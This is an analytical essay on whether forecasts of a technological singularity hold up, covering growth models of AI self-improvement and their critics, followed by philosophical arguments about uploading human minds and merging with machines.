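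*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the lack of a limit on resources. Its sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a logistic damping term and fits reasonably well. But an extra adjustable term usually improves a fit, and it does not identify what slowed the growth. The Albanian fact-checkers Faktoje (2024) point to falling birth rates since the 1960s. Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, helps explain why falling birth rates mattered so much. For most of the last 10,000 years, rising output led to more people, more capital and better technology, which raised output further. The demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries grow richer, broke the link between output and population.

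Von Foerster and colleagues had proposed families of just over two children as the remedy. They expected this to require a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", which would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. In most countries, families shrank without one. The forecast failed because people changed their behaviour in a way that nothing in nearly twenty centuries of population estimates had suggested.

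### Kurzweil's law and Bostrom's takeoff model

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress compounds at a rising rate. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that the word "singularity" comes from the point where a mathematical function, here the rate of progress, breaks down because it goes to infinity. Kurzweil's own curve has no such point, although the word suggests a hyperbola, which does. Ord found that Kurzweil could not see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world", and so preferred the equation dx/dt = a·x·log x.

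This equation produces double exponential growth, in which the logarithm of x grows exponentially. If x rises from 10 to 100 in one decade, it reaches 10,000 in the second and 100 million in the third, but it stays finite at every later date. Ord says the equation would make sense if x were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as their number grew, in proportion to its logarithm. Their total output would then grow as x·log x.

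Kurzweil believed that long-run data on technology already showed a double exponential. He has forecast AI that can do everything a human can by 2029, and a billionfold increase in people's effective intelligence by 2045. A billionfold increase is thirty doublings, or one every six or seven months if they all fell between those two dates. Even if computers improved that fast, people would gain the same increase only if they merged with the computers, and the curve does not show that they would.

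Bostrom's model, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, does have a singularity. The speed at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, weighted by the quality of that effort, divided by the system's "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. In Thorstad's account of the model, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, so that a constant design effort would double intelligence every 18 months. Once the machine starts to contribute to its own design, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

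These figures follow if the machine's contribution starts equal to that of all its outside designers and grows in proportion to its intelligence, while the designers' contribution stays constant. With intelligence I equal to 1 at the start, the equation is dI/dt = a·I·(1 + I). Once I is large, the 1 hardly matters, and the curve is almost the same hyperbola that von Foerster fitted to population.

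Bostrom supports the assumption of falling recalcitrance with Moore's law. Thorstad replies that machines have not doubled in intelligence each time chips doubled in transistors, and that the research effort needed to sustain the doublings rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The second point weakens the assumption less than he thinks. Doubling every two years over that period multiplied the number of transistors on a chip about three million times. Bostrom defines recalcitrance per unit, and effort per added transistor fell enormously even though effort per doubling rose. Correcting for the eighteenfold rise lowers e from 1 to about 0.8, which still gives a singularity. Thorstad's objection to this step therefore depends on his first point, that extra transistors do not bring proportionate extra intelligence.

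### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will keep accelerating until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He does not say that this is physically impossible. He begins by arguing that the claim is implausible at the outset and so needs strong evidence, while its defenders have offered little more than suggestive considerations. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, reply that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly treats the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable but rapid gains that matter for safety as credible. This concedes a good deal to Thorstad, since a machine could improve very fast for a year without ending up as far beyond people as people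 are beyond mice.

Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad doubts that AI researchers would escape this, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them. Most defenders of an intelligence explosion accept the point but reply that the number of AI researchers could grow faster than the difficulty of the problems.

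Thorstad's third objection is that one bottleneck is enough to slow a whole process. If engineers make nine-tenths of the steps instantaneous but cannot speed up the last tenth, the process runs only ten times faster. Mines, power plants and chip factories all take time to build. Yudkowsky observes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that an intelligent system, unlike a pile of uranium, will look for a way around whatever holds it back. It may not find one quickly, or at all. But even if a tenfold speed-up were the limit, it would be a drastic change.

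Physical limits come fourth. Transistors are already about ten atoms across, chips overheat if engineers push more energy through them, and a new semiconductor plant costs billions. Ord adds other limits, including the best performance a neural network can reach and the information missing from any training data. He thinks an explosion might stop well short of the limits of intelligence itself. Nobody knows how high these limits are, so they matter more for where an explosion would end than for whether it could start.

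The fifth objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which computing power rose exponentially and performance rose at best linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, and Thorstad asks what that could mean.

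Ord's work gives a partial answer. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Linear growth in Elo points is therefore exponential growth in odds. This applies less neatly to weather forecasts, and it creates a difficulty for both sides. If machine ability grows exponentially on one natural scale and linearly on another, the claim that intelligence is growing exponentially depends partly on the choice of scale. A true singularity would appear on both scales, because a quantity that becomes infinite also has an infinite logarithm. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects one.

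### Whether AI research speeds itself up

Kurzweil and Bostrom relied on the history of hardware. More recent work focuses on software, because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas better chips take years to make. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence up to September 2026. Its many co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the chief scientist of OpenAI.

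AI is taking over work at the AI laboratories very quickly, according to their own measurements. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. They completed 1% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. Google uses AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take human experts. That length used to double every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. If this continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that would take human experts several months.

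AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. AI could write every line of code, and research could still have to wait for experiments to finish or for people to decide what to try. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers solve in hours or days. Ord worries that METR's measure, which resembles an engineer's mean time between failures, could rise to infinity if a system became perfectly reliable at just one kind of computer task, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

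To find out whether the process feeds on itself, researchers estimate a number called r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of research effort. Chan and colleagues derive its importance from this equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is research effort. λ measures how much additional researchers contribute, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Substituting A for E turns the equation into the general one for growth, with e = λ − β. Since r = λ/β, e is above zero whenever r is above 1. The model already represents Thorstad's fishing pond as β, so the question is whether λ is larger than β.

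Ho and Whitfill, whose 2025 figures Chan and colleagues use, found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one lies entirely above 1. The average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β give an e of 0.39, which means each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as the recent trend suggests, nine doublings take 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

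If the same series continues, it becomes infinite after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues know that their equation breaks down in this limit, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware has a top speed. But the tenfold speed-up comes only two months before the point where the model must be false. Whether the speed-up happens depends on when the curve starts to flatten. That can't be predicted from an estimate of r, and the population formula also worked well until shortly before it failed.

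The value of 1.40 for λ is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the work done. In the economic theory behind the equation, as Ord describes it, λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, e would fall just below zero and there would be no acceleration. This calculation may understate e, since the two numbers come from the same data and a lower λ would probably go with a lower β. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research effort by counting how many people published papers. Their data also come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more computers. Other omissions, such as improvements made to a model after its main training, bias the estimates in the opposite direction.

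Computing power might also limit progress directly. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but nobody yet knows how far this approach will work. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from AI are still too small for an explosion, but that the newest systems are probably getting close to the level needed.

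OpenAI's computers could do the work of some 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than current systems. They can generate about ten trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher a working day. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimated that AI research effort would keep growing about 25-fold a year once it matched human effort, which grows by around 4% a year. Efficiency gains account for a factor of 10 and additional computers for a factor of 2.5. They expected a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

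All these calculations count copies of an AI system as separate researchers. When Kirk-Giannini and Davidson asked for comments on their paper, one reader objected that AI copies are identical, whereas each human researcher brings new ideas, training and background. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring people has to hire weaker and weaker candidates. The reader accepted that a few copies would add a few engineers' worth of output, but expected diminishing returns after that, because copies of one engineer would all share that engineer's blind spots. They disagree about λ, and an experiment with real AI systems could do more to settle this than further argument.

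### Generation time

Ord thinks these models leave out an important delay. They treat improvement as continuous, but in practice each system takes time to design, train and test before it can help to build the next. Ord calls this the generation time. Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into that time, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. The improvements must also add up without limit, though each can be smaller than the last. If generation times have a minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite, however much each generation improves.

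The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in 1942, shows how much the speed of growth depends on the time between generations. Yudkowsky writes that each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If all of them had emerged at once, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same average of 1.0006.

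Training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord expects AI to shorten that, but not to near zero. He describes a plausible sequence in which progress is exponential at human speed, accelerates while generation times fall, becomes exponential again at machine speed, and finally levels off. He proposes that governments require laboratories to report their generation times. He also warns that no finite record of growth can show whether a process will explode. Monthly gains of 10%, 20% and 30% look like the start of a hyperbola, but if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the total would never become infinite.

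### From machine progress to people

Researchers who measured r and the generation time exactly would know roughly how fast machines were going to improve, but not which human traits would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold acceleration by imagining that the technology of 1925 to 2025 arrived on schedule while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Decisions would get worse because people could not keep up. This comparison assumes that people keep thinking at their present speed. Chan and colleagues mention, as a more speculative possibility, that AI might hasten brain–computer interfaces that let people think and coordinate much faster, an outcome that fits the same growth curve for machines.

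Slow growth also leaves open whether human nature would change. In Yudkowsky's scenario of an "intelligence fizzle", life continues mostly as before, and attempts to raise human intelligence with drugs, genetic engineering or brain implants fail. They fail because he also assumes that most intelligence is impossible to reproduce or not worth the cost. Without that assumption, machine progress could stall while biologists found a drug that improved everyone's memory.

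## Thought experiments about uploaded and merged minds

No uploaded people exist, so there is no trend to measure. Philosophers who want to know what would happen to a person who merged with a machine, or moved into one, have to imagine a case in detail and work out what would be true in it. Their conclusions depend on theories of consciousness and personal identity, which philosophers have disagreed about for centuries.

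### Vinge's strongly superhuman minds

Vinge thought the best way to guess at the future was to think about strongly superhuman minds, which differ from ours in more than speed. He imagined the best outcome anyone could hope for, in which people become their own successors, those who prefer to stay as they are are treated kindly, and anyone can live as long as the universe lasts.

Even then, Vinge argued, a mind of fixed capacity could not live forever. Within a few thousand years it would keep having the same thoughts, more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person. To go on living it would have to grow, but he questioned how much fellow-feeling it could then have with its earlier self. The later being would be everything the earlier one was, and vastly more. Vinge compared this to the conjecture that life on Earth began as an addition to growing crystals and gradually developed out of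 them.

Vinge's claim that a mind of fixed capacity would turn into a tape loop after a few thousand years must be a guess about psychology, perhaps that old habits and interests would crowd out new ones. Mathematics shows only that a closed system with a finite number of states must eventually return to one of them. A device with just 100 on–off switches has about 10³⁰ states, and at a billion states a second it could run for 40 trillion years without repeating one. Nobody has lived long enough to test the psychological guess, and a mind of fixed capacity could also forget old things to make room for new ones. Vinge also asks a good question about how much fellow-feeling a mind could have for a self it has far outgrown, but he doesn't show that it would have none. Many old people are fond of the child they used to be, though they have little in common with that child.

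He also expected superhuman minds to exchange information much faster than speech or writing allows. He thought even a link carrying 100 bits a second into the brain would greatly help a stroke patient, and that a plug into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second. With enough bandwidth, the boundary between two minds becomes a matter of degree. Pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on.

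This is why Vinge thought the new era would not fit ordinary ideas of good and evil. Those ideas, he wrote, assume "isolated, immutable minds" with only thin connections between them. If a copy of Anna robs Ben and then merges with both of them, the thief and the victim become parts of one mind, and a court would not know whom to punish or compensate. Promises, property and consent raise similar problems. Vinge still expected some ethics to apply. He mentioned a rule he remembered as Good's, that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you, and he wondered whether bandwidth could distinguish self from others. Some moral judgements, such as the judgement that pain is bad, would probably survive with little change because they don't depend on counting people.

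Vinge calls copying and merging selves essential to strong superhumanity, so they are part of what he means by the term. He describes what such a mind would be like, but does not show that any human will ever have one.

### Four places for people

Chalmers identified four possibilities for people in a world with superintelligent machines. People could become extinct, or they could live in isolation from the machines, with one side or both in its own virtual world. They could also share a world with the machines as inferiors, or become superintelligent themselves, which he calls integration.

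He sets aside extinction, isolation and inferiority mainly because they are unattractive. Isolation would be like a country shutting out all foreign culture and technology. Inferiority would threaten the significance of people's lives, though he grants that it might be more appealing if the machines valued human happiness above everything else. These are reasons to want integration, but they don't make it more likely. His only argument about likelihood is that inferiority may be unworkable, because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than people. That argument doesn't make extinction or isolation any less likely. The outcome could also differ from person to person, as in Vinge's happy ending, where some people become superhuman and others stay behind.

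Integration might start with enhancing the living brain, but as long as some of a person's thinking takes place in neurons, those neurons limit its overall speed and capacity. Chalmers therefore expects that people who want to keep up with the machines will probably give up their biological brains eventually. Others could keep their brains and accept what he calls "an increasingly slow biological embodiment".

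He describes three ways to upload a mind to a computer. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, examine it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the result into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach themselves to single neurons, learn to imitate them and take their place, until no original neuron is left. In non-destructive uploading, a scanner records the working brain in enough detail to copy it without harming it. No such scanner was in prospect when he wrote.

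### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Uploading would be a poor way to survive if the upload behaved like the original person but felt nothing. Scientists have no instrument that detects consciousness, and no generally accepted theory of which systems have it. Functionalist theories hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so a computer with the right organization could be conscious. Biological theories hold that consciousness is essentially biological, so no computer could have it.

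Chalmers defends the functionalist side with a thought experiment about gradual uploading. He assumes that a computer can calculate what each neuron does, so that engineers can make a replacement that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Each new part does exactly what the old part did, so the person behaves as they would have done without the operation. If they said before that they were conscious, they still say so.
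2. As the replacement goes on, consciousness either vanishes suddenly, fades gradually or stays.
3. It does not vanish suddenly. If it vanished when surgeons replaced one component, they could replace that component in ten smaller steps instead. Either the loss would spread over several steps, which is fading, or it would still happen all at once. By repeating this they would arrive at fading, or at a single neuron or something even smaller that makes the difference between full consciousness and none, which is very hard to believe.
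4. It does not fade. If it did, a half-replaced person might see only in black and white while naming every colour correctly and insisting that nothing had changed. They would be conscious, yet badly wrong about their own experience.
5. So consciousness stays throughout, and the finished upload is conscious.

If the argument works, consciousness depends on how a system is organized, not on what it is made of. Chalmers thinks simulating consciousness would produce real consciousness, just as a simulated computer is a real computer, whereas a simulated rainstorm is not wet.

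Biological theorists, who think consciousness is more like wetness, can accept the first step and reject the fourth. The half-replaced person would keep praising the sunset even if the experience were fading, because the new parts move the mouth just as the neurons did. It would be strange for someone to be so wrong about their own mind, but everything we know about people's insight into their own experience comes from people with ordinary brains, and it may not apply after such an unusual operation.

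Chalmers admits that fading experience, though strange, is "not logically impossible". He points out that nobody understands how neurons produce consciousness either. Since we know of no difference in principle between neurons and silicon that would matter, he thinks we should assume by default that both can be conscious. But each of us knows firsthand that at least one brain is conscious, and we have no such knowledge of any computer. The replacement argument makes the biological view harder to accept, but it doesn't refute it.

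The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield raised the practical difficulty that neurons constantly adapt to new situations. Chalmers replied that engineers would also have to simulate the chemistry behind these adaptations, which makes the task larger but not impossible in principle. He added that an upload need not match the brain perfectly. If its errors are no larger than the brain's ordinary fluctuations, it will do things the person might have done, even if not exactly what they would have done.

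Chalmers combines the argument with a forecast that once people have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that these friends and relatives are conscious. This conditional forecast about human attitudes is plausible, but it would be just as plausible if the biological theorists were right, because by assumption the partial uploads behave the same way in either case. Later generations might become quite certain that uploads are conscious without better evidence than we have.

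### Whether the upload would be the same person

A conscious upload might still be a different person from the one who was uploaded. If you had a twin whose brain matched yours molecule for molecule, the twin would have experiences just like yours, but if you died, the twin's survival would not keep you alive. So having the same brain organization does not make two beings the same person.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a later being the same person as an earlier one. Biological theories require the brain or the organism to survive intact. A person can hold such a theory and still believe that computers could be conscious. Psychological theories require the right kind of mental continuity, in which later memories and other mental states resemble earlier ones and are caused by them. Closest-continuer theories identify a person with whichever later being is most closely related to them,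 within certain limits. The table shows what each theory is usually taken to imply, assuming that the upload is conscious.

| Theory of identity | Destructive uploading | Gradual uploading | Non-destructive uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | You die, and the upload is someone new. | You die at some stage. | You stay in your body, and the upload is someone new. |
| Psychological | You survive as the upload. | You survive. | Both beings have a claim to be you. |
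| Closest continuer | You survive as the upload. | You survive. | You stay in your body, and the upload is someone new. |

Chalmers applies each theory to destructive and non-destructive uploading. Whether someone survives gradual uploading follows from each theory's definition of personal identity, although a biological theorist would find it hard to say exactly when the person died.

The philosopher Eric Olson explains that the hope of moving into a computer relies on the psychological theory. He adds that the person in the computer might be human psychologically but not biologically, since they would not be made of flesh and blood. If the psychological theory is true, someone could survive the loss of everything that made them a member of the human species. Forecasts that human beings will disappear and that everyone now alive will survive could therefore both come true.

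Chalmers gives an argument for each side. The pessimistic one begins with a non-destructive upload, in which a scanner copies Dave into a computer without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's friends and possessions. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the body is alive, it is hard to see how destroying the body could turn him into Dave, so destructive uploading would kill Dave. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, objects that this puts BioDave's judgement above DigiDave's. DigiDave will feel sure that the procedure worked, and BioDave will feel equally sure that it failed.

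The optimistic argument starts with a case in which surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Replacing 1% does not seem to turn anyone into a different person. If Dave remains the same person through each month, he is still Dave after 100 months, when none of his old brain is left. The surgeons could also finish in hours, minutes or seconds, and no particular speed seems to separate survival from death. At the limit they replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading, so Dave survives that too.

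The two conclusions contradict each other, so at least one of the arguments must fail. The optimistic argument resembles the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing all of them does. Perhaps survival comes in degrees and Dave dies a little each month. Chalmers answers that the normal replacement of matter in our brains might then be slowly killing us all. A biological theorist could reply that the body replaces living tissue with more living tissue, while the surgeons do not.

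Chalmers thinks the best reply for pessimists about uploading is that people survive gradual uploading but not instant uploading, because the intermediate stages preserve the person's identity. Similarly, a ship remains the same ship if its crew replaces the planks one by one, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends a view of this kind, arguing against Wiley and Koene that gradual uploading differs metaphysically from scanning and copying. The difference involves immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its own later states.

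Chalmers recommends that the optimist treat non-destructive uploading as a case of fission. Derek Parfit imagined the two halves of a person's brain working in two different bodies. He held that the original person would be identical to neither of the resulting people, but would have the relation that matters in survival with both. In the same sense, Dave could survive as both BioDave and DigiDave. Chalmers leans towards optimism. He would be happy to upload gradually, but would hesitate before destructive uploading.

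Anyone with enough money or suitable insurance can already arrange to have their brain frozen after death, and Chalmers notes that their views on uploading may affect the instructions they leave. Someone who thinks uploading is death will want future doctors to revive the tissue itself. In a survey described in Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead*, neuroscientists gave a median probability of about 40% that a whole brain could be emulated from preserved tissue, although their answers varied widely. Chalmers also considers uploads that a superintelligence might reconstruct from a dead person's videos, writings and medical scans.

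### Corabi and Schneider's objections

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that anyone could survive either kind of uploading. According to Chalmers, they argue that in destructive uploading a person could go from a body in Australia to a computer in the United States without passing through any place in between, and that objects do not move like that. Chalmers replies that some objects do. He says Yale University moved from Wethersfield to New Haven in 1713, and that a decree could have moved it instantly. Databases also jump from one machine to another.

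These examples refute the general claim about objects, but they may not tell us much about people. The location of a university like Yale is largely a matter of what people agree to say, so Chalmers's warning about the rebuilt ship applies here too. He warns that questions about ships may be partly verbal, while the question of our own survival seems to go deeper.

Corabi and Schneider think gradual uploading has the same problem, because at some dramatic moment the computer assembles the data and a new being comes into existence. Chalmers believes they have misunderstood the procedure. The mind starts out 100% biological, then becomes 99% biological and 1% silicon, and so on. One working system exists the whole time, so if the person moves to silicon at all, they move one neuron at a time.

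They also argue that if gradual uploading preserved a stream of consciousness, it could preserve the same stream in two places at once, which would make two people out of one. Chalmers answers that a second copy would be only a backup unless it also exchanged signals with the remaining brain, in which case the brain and both copies would form a single system. If the copies later separated, that would be another case of fission, which is puzzling, but surgically dividing a living brain would be just as puzzling. This reply seems fair, because a theory of identity has to deal with divided brains whether or not anyone builds an upload.

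Barry Dainton, another philosopher in the 2012 symposium, held that a person continues wherever their stream of consciousness continues, or could have continued if they had not been asleep. He concluded that people would survive gradual uploading but not destructive uploading. Chalmers agrees that continuity of consciousness is the best guide to survival, but doubts that it is infallible. He takes seriously the possibility that survival is a further fact beyond every kind of continuity, in which case we might never learn from philosophy or science whether anyone survives an upload.

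Chalmers has more sympathy for the opposite view, that there are no deep facts about survival. On this view, many relations connect a person today with a person tomorrow, and none of them has absolute importance. The psychologist Susan Blackmore defends a strong version, in which reason does not require people to have a special concern for their own future. Chalmers says he finds this concern impossible to give up. But if there are no deep facts about survival, and people come to care about their uploaded selves as they now care about their future biological selves, uploading will be on a par with ordinary survival. Forecasters could at least try to study whether people will come to care in this way, since that is a question about human attitudes.

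Uploaded people might then enhance themselves until their minds worked in a completely different way. Chalmers thinks the original person would survive this too, if the changes came one component at a time with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. Despite that continuity, the loss of fellow-feeling that worried Vinge could occur. The person at each stage might care about the one just before but not about the one a thousand stages back. So even if people survive integration, they may no longer value anything they value now.

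### Shanahan's minds without a self

People care about these puzzles because they want to go on living as themselves. In *Satori Before Singularity*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2012) suggested that a superior intelligence might not share this concern. He uses "AI+" for a mind that has a better way of thinking than ours, which excludes minds that are only faster, larger or more numerous. He thinks an inbuilt belief in a sharp division between an inner self and an outer world limits human thinking. Evolution gave people this belief because it promotes the survival of the individual and its offspring, but an AI would not have to inherit it.

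Shanahan illustrates the idea with imaginary intelligent creatures borrowed from the philosopher John Campbell. They constantly split like amoebas and fuse with one another, passing on their psychological traits each time. Campbell thought they would be incapable of thoughts about "I". Since constant interruptions might also prevent them from reasoning, Shanahan gives them stable periods long enough to complete a train of thought. They could then do science and even wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything they perceive is an illusion. Descartes found that he could not doubt his own existence as a thinker, but these creatures would more naturally conclude only that there is thought. They would also see little point in asking whether they will survive.

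Software is easy to copy, split and join, so AI systems could live this way more easily than animals. But people who uploaded themselves would not automatically become such creatures. Shanahan says that the human limitation extends to any artificial mind based on the human blueprint, and an upload would copy a person's fear of death. For uploaded people to lose that fear, they would have to be redesigned, or years of copying and merging would have to gradually remove it. Vinge's superhumans might go through something like that, but neither writer shows that uploaded people would.

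Shanahan added that an AI without a self might have no wish to build a successor, which would end an intelligence explosion early. Chalmers found it striking that these superintelligent beings shared the Buddhist and Wittgensteinian views Shanahan himself found most sympathetic. He joked that, by the same reasoning, they would certainly be dualists like him. He thought they would more likely have insights nobody has anticipated. Shanahan was not trying to make an empirical prediction, and he doubted that people have the concepts to understand all the alternatives.

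### What philosophers think about uploading

The 2020 PhilPapers survey included a question on whether uploading is survival or death. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report that, of the roughly 1,000 academic philosophers who answered, 54% accepted or leaned towards death, 27.5% chose survival, and 18% gave some other answer. Many had volunteered to answer this question in addition to their required ones. After correction for this, and for gender and area of specialization, death still led by about two to one.

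The same survey asked about a teletransporter, which destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy from new matter. In this case, 40% of respondents said the person dies and 35% said the person survives. Uploading and teletransportation both destroy the original, but the teletransporter makes another biological brain, so part of the difference in answers probably comes from doubts about whether a computer can be conscious. The correlations fit this explanation. The belief that people survive uploading had a correlation of 0.65 with the belief that they survive teletransportation, 0.36 with the psychological theory of identity, and 0.36 with willingness to call AI systems conscious.

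Philosophers who accept the same theory of identity can still disagree about a particular case. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, 67% of those who favoured a psychological theory thought people would survive the teletransporter, while 22% thought they would die. Among those who favoured a biological theory, 12% thought people would survive and 70% thought they would die.

PhilPapers' *Survey questions* described uploading only as "brain replaced by digital emulation", which leaves open whether the replacement is gradual or all at once, the difference that matters most to Chalmers. The answer "death" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the upload would have no experiences or that it would be somebody else.

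A majority of philosophers can be wrong, so the survey is weak evidence about what would happen to an uploaded person. It is more useful as a baseline for Chalmers's forecast that experience with gradual uploads would convince most people that uploaded people survive. Without such experience, opinion has changed little. According to Bourget and Chalmers, 36% of philosophers at comparable departments chose survival in the teletransporter case in both 2009 and 2020, while the share choosing death rose from 31% to 34%.

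Suppose most people upload themselves. They will have survived in a new form if functionalism and the psychological theory of identity are true, but if the biological theories are true, they will be dead and replaced by machines that talk like them. An observer would hear the same conversations in both cases, including the same assurances that the upload had gone well. So, given a theory of mind, we can use the thought experiments to work out what uploading would mean for people, but not to predict whether people will do it. That depends on factors such as cost, law and competition, which Hanson considers in his work on a society of uploads. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot know in advance what some life-changing experiences will be like, so even someone sure of surviving might refuse.

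## Predictions drawn from theories of human nature and society

To predict whether people would upload themselves or merge with machines, a forecaster needs a theory of what people want, or of what competition would force them to do regardless. Many writers who apply such theories also have strong feelings about the outcome, so readers can easily mistake a hope or a warning for a forecast. Kurzweil welcomes nearly everything he predicts. Hanson forecasts a society that horrifies many of his readers, but he doesn't recommend it. Bioconservatives mostly argue that people should refuse certain changes rather than predict that they will.

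### Kurzweil's merger with machines

Kurzweil expects people to begin connecting the outer layer of the brain to computers in the cloud in the 2030s. He bases this prediction on a theory of evolution in six epochs, which *Immortality through AI?* (Faruque, 2026) describes and then criticizes from the standpoint of Islamic philosophy. Atoms formed in the first epoch, DNA came to store information in the second, brains did so in the third, and people added technology in the fourth, which is still going on. In the fifth, people merge with their technology, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe and turns matter into computers. Kurzweil thinks tools give an advantage to any creature that is intelligent and physically able to alter its surroundings, so merging with technology would continue what human beings have always done.

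But we can't infer from a long trend towards better tools whether people will put those tools inside their bodies. So far they have kept nearly all their technology outside, and a phone that answers any question offers part of what a brain implant would, without surgery.

Kurzweil also theorizes that people want to change their bodies and minds. They already do so with medicine, cosmetics, drugs, books and self-discipline apps, and he thinks they would go much further if they could. He complains that his own brain, which evolved for a prehistoric environment, learns too slowly, forgets too easily and has fears he cannot reprogram. After the merger, he says, people will have complete control over who they become.

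Complete control over their own minds would make people harder to predict. Someone who is ashamed of being lazy could remove either the laziness or the shame, and the two edits would produce very different people. Kurzweil assumes that people would change their conduct to fit their present values, but if they could also edit those values, what they want now would be a poor guide to what they will want later.

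Some critics say that people who merge with machines would no longer be human. Kurzweil replies by asking whether a person with a bionic heart is still human, and then whether someone with ten nanobots (microscopic robots) in the brain is, or someone with 500 million. He thinks it would be absurd to draw the line at 650 million. This shows that any exact boundary would be arbitrary, but two things can differ without an exact boundary between them, as day and night do.

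He also predicts that people will call up spiritual experiences at will, because he regards such experiences as states of the brain. Even if he is right about the brain, a monk may care about the discipline as well as the feeling, and a churchgoer may care whether God exists. Whether they would use a device instead of praying depends on what they think prayer is for.

David Pearce, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, predicts that people will abolish all physical and mental pain within the next thousand years. His programme, the "Hedonistic Imperative", is about what people ought to do. To predict that they will do it, he has to assume that later generations will agree with him and that nobody will want to keep grief.

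Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, objects that Kurzweil treats acceleration as destiny. Her own prediction draws on biosemiotics, the study of how living things interpret signs. An organism gives meaning to what sustains or threatens it, so she predicts that an immortal being with nothing to lose could process information forever without anything mattering to it. Her theory supports this prediction only for beings that nothing can harm. A cure for ageing would not create such beings, because people who had stopped ageing could still lose a friend or a home.

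### Bostrom on posthuman capacities and life without work

Bostrom (2008) makes more careful claims in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. He considers three general capacities: staying healthy, thinking, and feeling emotions and responding well to them. He argues that some lives in which at least one of these capacities is far greater would be extremely good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for people who are now human. He imagines someone who has just turned 170, feels stronger than ever, and enjoys music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above background music in a shop.

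He starts from things people already value, such as health, understanding and friendship, and asks why the most that humans can now have of them should be the best amount. He doesn't claim that every posthuman life would be good, or that people will choose one. A reader could accept his argument and still expect most people to refuse, out of fear or habit or because their friends were refusing.

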